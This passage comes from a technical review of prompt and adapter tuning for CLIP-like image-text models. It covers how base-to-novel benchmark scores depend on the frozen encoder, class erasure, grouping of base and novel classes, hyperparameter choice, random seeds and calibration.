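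The tests also differ. Zhu and colleagues train on all 200 bird species in their dataset and then measure skills such as reading charts. A closer equivalent of the base-to-novel test would train the model on 100 species and ask it to distinguish the other 100, with their names listed in the question. Scores on charts and documents don't measure whether tuning makes a text-generating model worse at distinguishing new classes of the same kind, which is where CoOp's performance drops most.

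## What the benchmarks measure

CLIP's base-to-novel test measures how well a tuned model distinguishes new classes of the same kind as those it was tuned on. Most of the evidence for the remedies comes from this test, but its scores depend on more than the tuning method. Other factors include the frozen model's accuracy, the list of class names and the random seed.

### How much of the score comes from the frozen model

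Bensaid and colleagues tested how far a very simple method can get with a better encoder. Their Text-As-Shot Probe (TASP) trains a linear classifier on frozen image features and counts each class name as extra training images. The idea comes from a small statistical model. Suppose the image features of a class scatter around a mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and the text feature $t$ is a noisy guess at the same mean with variance $\tau^2$. Given $n$ images with average feature $\bar x$, the best estimate of the mean is

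$$\hat m = \frac{n\bar x + \kappa t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

so the name is worth $\kappa$ images. For CLIP, the value that worked best on validation data was 4. The name then has 80% of the weight with one shot and 20% with 16. A novel class has no images, so its estimate is simply $t$, which is the zero-shot classifier.

TASP does the same in the base-to-novel test, using the trained probe for base classes and the unchanged text features for novel ones. Bensaid and colleagues also tried predicting the novel classifiers from the base ones using similarities between class names, and training one probe that included the novel names. On validation data, neither method did better than the unchanged text features.

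The table compares TASP with the best of the published CLIP results that Bensaid and colleagues list. PE-Core-L is a larger and newer image-text encoder than CLIP ViT-B/16, which most studies use.

| Method | Encoder | Base (%) | Novel (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| PromptSRC | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
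| MMRL | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.7 | 77.2 | 81.2 |
| DeAR (best without extra data) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.9 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| PromptKD with ATPrompt (best overall) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 84.4 |
| 2SFS | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 89.1 | 79.6 | 84.1 |
| TASP | PE-Core-L | 92.7 | 88.9 | 90.8 |

DeAR, a 2026 method, adapts CLIP according to the roles of its attention heads. PromptKD uses a larger teacher model and unlabelled images of the novel classes.

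TASP's harmonic mean of 90.8 is eight points above DeAR's, but its tuning added nothing on the novel classes, where its 88.9% is PE-Core-L's zero-shot accuracy. With that novel accuracy, a base accuracy of 77.3% would match DeAR's harmonic mean. Untuned PE-Core-L averages 83.8% when all the classes are in one list, and shorter lists are easier. The frozen model therefore very probably beats DeAR, the best CLIP method that uses no extra data.

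Higher accuracy on base classes can also raise the harmonic mean when accuracy on novel classes doesn't change. Bensaid and colleagues combined CLIP's features with those of DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text. Base accuracy rose to 88.8%, while novel accuracy stayed at CLIP's 74.3%. The resulting harmonic mean of 80.9 is higher than PromptSRC's, although PromptSRC is almost two points more accurate on novel classes.

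The choice of encoder can change which method scores highest. With 16 shots of every class, CLIP-LoRA beats TASP on CLIP ViT-B/16 by 83.1% to 81.4%. On the PE-Core model of the same size, TASP leads by 88.0% to 87.4%, and on PE-Core-L the two tie at 91.4%. Some gains researchers have credited to adaptation methods may therefore be specific to CLIP's weaker image features. TASP takes about a tenth of a second to train on a typical dataset once the features are stored, while CLIP-LoRA takes about 45 minutes.

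### Tuning a newer encoder

Performance on novel classes still drops with a better encoder. Bensaid and colleagues trained three prompt methods on PE-Core ViT-B/16, using the settings in each method's official code. The last column gives the change on CLIP ViT-B/16, based on the published results.

| Method on PE-Core ViT-B/16 | Base (%) | Novel (%) | Change in novel accuracy from frozen PE-Core (points) | Same change on CLIP (points) |
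|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASP, frozen text features for novel classes | 89.8 | 85.8 | 0 | 0 |
| CoOp | 89.2 | 81.3 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| KgCoOp | 88.6 | 86.8 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| PromptSRC | 90.2 | 86.3 | +0.5 | +1.9 |

CoOp loses less than half as many percentage points on novel classes with PE-Core as with CLIP, but PE-Core also makes fewer errors to begin with. Relative to the frozen model, CoOp makes 32% more errors on novel classes with PE-Core and 43% more with CLIP. KgCoOp adds a penalty that keeps text features near those of handwritten prompts. With PE-Core, this raises novel accuracy by 5.5 points over CoOp, almost the same as its 5.6-point gain over Yao and colleagues' run of CoOp on CLIP. Plain prompt tuning therefore still harms novel accuracy with the newer encoder, and the penalty still helps. With PE-Core, KgCoOp is also more accurate on novel classes than the frozen model.

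The PromptSRC figure is less certain because it comes from one valid seed. Twenty PromptSRC runs on PE-Core failed, with the training loss returning to $\ln C$, the loss of a model that gives each of $C$ classes the same probability. Bensaid and colleagues repeated each failed run once and left out the 14 that failed again, which favours PromptSRC.

The effect also varies between encoders. On SigLIP, another image-text model, CoOp's novel accuracy is 79.7%, only a point below the frozen model's 80.7%.

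### Novel classes are not new to CLIP

The tuning data contains no images of the novel classes, but CLIP's 400 million training pairs almost certainly included pictures of daisies and Boeing 737s. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) asked how well few-shot methods work on classes the model hasn't already learned. They could not retrain CLIP without those classes, so they removed what the trained model had learned about one dataset at a time.

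The erasure looks for weights that matter much more for the target dataset than for other data. For each weight $\theta_i$, it computes an importance score, the average squared gradient of the classification loss, once on the images to forget ($F^f_i$) and once on several datasets to keep ($F^r_i$). If $F^f_i > \alpha F^r_i$, it shrinks the weight:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F^r_i}{F^f_i},\, 1\right)\theta_i$$

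With $\lambda = 1$, for example, a weight that is 20 times as important for the erased dataset shrinks to 5% of its value. Kravets and colleagues then trained each method on labelled images of the erased classes and tested it on new images of the same classes. The table averages the results over seven datasets, including dogs, birds, cars and flowers. Their own method, SEPRES, combines learned prompts in both encoders with a free vector for each class.

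| Method | Original CLIP, average over 1–16 shots (%) | After erasure, average over 1–16 shots (%) | Original CLIP, 16 shots (%) | After erasure, 16 shots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 71.5 | 15.4 | 78.5 | 22.0 |
| KgCoOp | 69.2 | 6.8 | 72.6 | 10.9 |
| TaskRes | 65.3 | 9.4 | 69.5 | 20.9 |
| PromptSRC | 74.7 | 20.1 | 81.4 | 29.2 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 75.0 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 30.4 |
| SEPRES | 75.4 | 56.4 | 82.3 | 76.9 |

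Erasure cuts the untuned model's accuracy from 62.3% to about 3.5%. KgCoOp does worst of the methods in the table, which makes sense because its penalty keeps the prompt close to text features that no longer identify the classes. These results suggest that most few-shot methods mainly use what CLIP learned in pretraining.

That conclusion depends on whether erasure removes knowledge of the classes or damages the model's ability to learn them. SEPRES's results show that much of the visual information remains. With 16 shots, it scores 97.6% on the erased flowers, against 97.5% without erasure. CoOp scores 48.0% on the same flowers, so it must be failing to use information the model still has. CoOp can only build classifiers from what the text encoder produces for each name. If erasure gave many flower names nearly the same text feature, a shared prompt might be unable to separate them. That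 can't be the whole explanation, because TaskRes has a free vector for each class and still reaches only 15.9%. Its training settings may not allow those vectors to change enough.

Wider damage to the model also lowers the scores. Kravets and colleagues estimate that CLIP loses about 3% or less of its accuracy on unrelated datasets when they erase a dataset in their default setting. When they erased more aggressively, so that this loss reached 25%, CoOp's average fell from 15.4% to 8.0%. Zero-shot accuracy on the target classes was already close to zero in both settings, so most of this extra drop must come from damage elsewhere. The default setting could do similar damage on a smaller scale, especially to concepts close to the erased ones. For example, Kravets and colleagues expect that erasing the action "biking" also affects recognition of motorbikes.

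Kravets and colleagues checked the method with control models trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. For each of three groups (dogs, birds and vehicles), they trained one model without the group and another on all of ImageNet, then erased the group from the second. Few-shot accuracy was similarly low in both, with CoOp averaging 2.9% and 4.9% respectively across groups and shots. They take this as evidence that erasing classes has much the same effect as never training on them.

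But these models are weak, with accuracies of only about 48–56% on the classes they kept, and few-shot tuning barely works on them. The model trained without birds classifies 8.2% of them correctly before tuning, and CoOp with 16 images per class lowers this to 2.7%. When a method fails on two models, their scores will be similar whatever the reason. SEPRES does learn something, and its results differ clearly between the models. With 16 shots, it reaches 24.0% on classes absent from training and 41.8% on erased ones. Erased classes are therefore easier to relearn than new ones are to learn, at least in these models.

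None of this is a base-to-novel test, because every method trains on the classes it is tested on, but it does help to interpret novel accuracy. If someone erased the novel classes from CLIP before tuning, the frozen model would get almost all of them wrong, so tuning could hardly lower its accuracy on them. Novel accuracy in the standard test therefore largely measures how much of CLIP's existing knowledge survives tuning. That is the right measure of harm from tuning, but it is weak evidence of how a method would handle a product or disease that didn't exist when CLIP was trained.

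### When base and novel classes compete

The base-to-novel test scores base and novel classes separately, so it can't show whether a model would give a base class a higher score than the correct class for an image from a novel class. In this invented example, daisy and rose are base classes, and tulip and lily are novel. Each row gives one image's scores.

| Image | Daisy | Rose | Tulip | Lily | Separate lists | One list |
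|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | 29 | 24 | 23 | 22 | Correct | Correct |
| Rose | 25 | 30 | 22 | 24 | Correct | Correct |
| Tulip | 28 | 24 | 27 | 25 | Correct | Wrong (daisy) |
| Lily | 25 | 27 | 23 | 26 | Correct | Wrong (rose) |

The model's base and novel accuracy are both 100% when each group is tested separately, and so is their harmonic mean. When all four names are in one list, it gets every novel image wrong. Adding the same number to every base class's score leaves both accuracies unchanged, because the margins within each group stay the same. If the number is large enough, the model will never choose a novel class from a combined list. Training doesn't discourage this, because the cross-entropy loss includes only base names.

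Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoOp*, a different team from the one behind CoOp, express the problem as a product. If $g$ is the group that contains class $y$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid g, x)\; p(g \mid x)$$

The harmonic mean measures only the first factor, the choice within a group, and leaves out the second, the choice between groups. Zhou and colleagues compared CoOp and another prompt method, SHIP, with frozen CLIP. In some cases the harmonic mean rose while accuracy on the combined list fell, and in others the reverse happened.

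In the CoCoOp experiments, average accuracy on the combined list is about 6.6 points below the mean of base and novel accuracy for the frozen model and about 7.4 points below it for CoOp. The comparison is approximate because the groups don't contain equal numbers of images. Still, CoOp seems to lose only a little more than the frozen model on average, and most of the drop comes from the longer list itself.

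Several combinations in earlier sections used one classifier for base classes and the frozen text features for novel ones, which requires knowing in advance which group an image belongs to. Zhou and colleagues use the frozen model to pick the group. If its highest probability is for a base class, they use the tuned prompt to classify the image among the base classes. Otherwise they use the frozen model to classify it among the novel ones. They prove that this lowers an upper bound on the average loss, by an amount that grows with the share of base images and with the tuned prompt's advantage on them. The bound also includes the frozen model's error in picking the group, which tuning the prompt doesn't reduce.

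Their full method, DeCoOp, trains detectors to make that choice better. Each detector treats some of the base classes as if they were new. With $E_b$ as the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its predictions on the remaining base classes, and $E_n$ on the pretend new ones, it minimises

$$L_{\text{ce}} + \max(0,\; \gamma + E_b - E_n)$$

The second term is zero once predictions for the pretend new classes are more uncertain by at least $\gamma$. Several detectors use different splits, so that each base class is treated as new at least once. Zhou and colleagues report that DeCoOp's average accuracy on the combined list is about two points higher than that of the best earlier methods. The pretend new classes, like the held-out base classes discussed under early stopping, are useful only if real new classes behave similarly.

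### Settings chosen with extra labels

Many adapters need settings tuned on each target task. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues applied the best settings for one dataset to another, the adapters performed up to 21% worse than a simple linear probe. Their probe starts from CLIP's text features, keeps the class vectors at length one and uses CLIP's temperature. With one shot and ResNet-50, it averages 61.28% over 11 datasets, while a probe that starts from random weights averages 30.42%. Much of the linear probe's poor reputation may therefore come from how researchers set it up.

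With one fixed configuration for every dataset and no validation images, the simple probe reaches 74.37% at 16 shots. CLIP-Adapter reaches 73.35%, Tip-Adapter with trained features 71.40% and TaskRes 74.42%.

Fixed settings have a larger effect under domain shift. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 models trained on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested on the usual four shifted versions of ImageNet.

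| Method, fixed settings | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 68.71 | 57.17 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 68.46 | 50.72 |
| Tip-Adapter, trained features | 51.71 | 35.58 |
| TaskRes, with tuned text projection | 70.84 | 55.35 |
| Linear probe from text features | 69.73 | 53.65 |
| CLAP | 73.38 | 60.04 |

TaskRes with the tuned projection averaged 59.49% on these sets in its original paper, two points above the frozen model, but here it averages almost two points below the frozen model. Whether an adapter appears to help or harm robustness can therefore depend on who chooses the settings and what data they use to choose them.

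CLAP, the method of Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, adds a penalty for moving each class vector $w_c$ away from its text feature $t_c$:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \sum_c \lambda_c \|w_c - t_c\|^2$$

The weight $\lambda_c$ starts from the average probability that frozen CLIP gives to the correct class on that class's training images, so it needs no validation set. A class that CLIP recognises with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.9, while one at 20% gets 0.2 and can move more freely. This addresses the worry that anchoring preserves mistakes, but only for classes with training images.

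Images set aside for validation could be used for training instead. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared CLAP, trained on all the labelled images, with methods that held some out for validation. With one training image and one validation image per class, CLAP scored 66.1% and the best of the other methods scored 64.7%. With 16 training images and four validation images per class, CLAP scored 75.1% and a method that fine-tunes part of the encoder scored 77.1%. Holding out validation images seems to be worthwhile only when labels are fairly plentiful.

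A setting shared across datasets can be chosen with much less validation data. Bensaid and colleagues chose two settings for all datasets at once, and their averages changed by at most 0.3 points when they used far fewer validation images.

### Seeds and repeated runs

EuroSAT accounts for a large part of many methods' average gains, and it is the noisiest dataset. It has five base and five novel classes, so if a model begins to misclassify every image of one novel class, novel accuracy drops by about 20 points and the 11-dataset average by almost two. In the ablation by Marouf and colleagues, the standard deviation of CoOp's harmonic mean on EuroSAT is 5.75 points across three seeds.

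Averaging three seeds reduces the standard deviation on EuroSAT from 5.75 points to about 3.3, and averaging over 11 datasets reduces its contribution to 0.30. If two methods are both this noisy, the difference between their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 points from EuroSAT alone. A lead of half a point in average harmonic mean is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, unless the lead also appears on the other datasets. Smaller differences can be informative when the methods vary less between seeds.

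The way researchers summarise results across random seeds can affect a score more than the choice of method. Marouf and colleagues report an average harmonic mean of 77.23 for DMC with CoOp, using the mean of three seeds. Using the best seed on each dataset gives 79.04. They warn readers not to compare the two figures, because the gap of 1.8 points is more than twice DMC's lead over MERGETUNE.

Repeated runs of CoOp also differ substantially from the published scores.

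| Dataset | Published HM for CoOp | HM in the DMC ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 74.06 | 80.51 ± 1.54 |
| Caltech101 | 93.73 | 94.42 ± 0.60 |
| StanfordCars | 68.13 | 71.98 ± 0.70 |
| EuroSAT | 68.69 | 71.18 ± 5.75 |

On Flowers102 and StanfordCars, the difference is far larger than the variation between seeds. The ablation used batches of 128 images, compared with 32 in Marouf and colleagues' main runs. A larger batch means fewer updates per epoch, so the prompt may have been trained less, and less training usually helps CoOp on novel classes. This is only a possible explanation, since the runs may differ in other ways.

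CoOp's average accuracy on novel classes also varies, from 63.22% in the original run to 68.84% in the DPC experiments. A new method that scores 70% would beat the lower figure by almost seven points but the higher one by just over one. Many papers copy the original figure, so they probably overstate how much their methods improve on a well-run CoOp.

Some differences between runs come from the software. Bensaid and colleagues found that a popular library by default loads OpenAI's CLIP weights with a slightly different activation function from the one used in pretraining. This lowered zero-shot accuracy by up to 16 points in their measurements, without any warning. CoOp's code also draws ImageNet's training images from a file list whose order depends on the computer, so the same seed can select different images on different machines.

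### Confidence on novel classes

Accuracy counts only the top choice, so it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities can be trusted. Suppose a model chooses between two classes and scores its choice 1 higher than the other. The softmax gives that choice a probability of 73%. Doubling all the scores raises this to 88% without changing the prediction. If 73% of such predictions are right, the original model is well calibrated and the one with doubled scores is overconfident by 15 percentage points, but both have the same accuracy and harmonic mean.

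The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. Both calibration studies discussed earlier found that models were overconfident on novel classes after prompt tuning, and Wang and colleagues reduced the calibration error without lowering accuracy. Two prompts with the same harmonic mean can therefore differ in how much a user should trust their probabilities.

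Confidence also matters for recognising that an image belongs to a new class. On StanfordCars, Zhou and colleagues used the highest class probability to separate base images from novel ones, expecting novel images to get lower values. They measured the separation with AUROC, the chance that a random base image gets a higher value than a random novel one. CoOp's AUROC was lower than the frozen model's. Raising every image's confidence without changing their order would leave AUROC unchanged, so this is a different problem from general overconfidence. CoOp must have changed the order, giving some novel cars higher confidence than base cars that the frozen model had ranked above them. A confidence threshold would then either accept more novel cars as familiar or reject more base cars.
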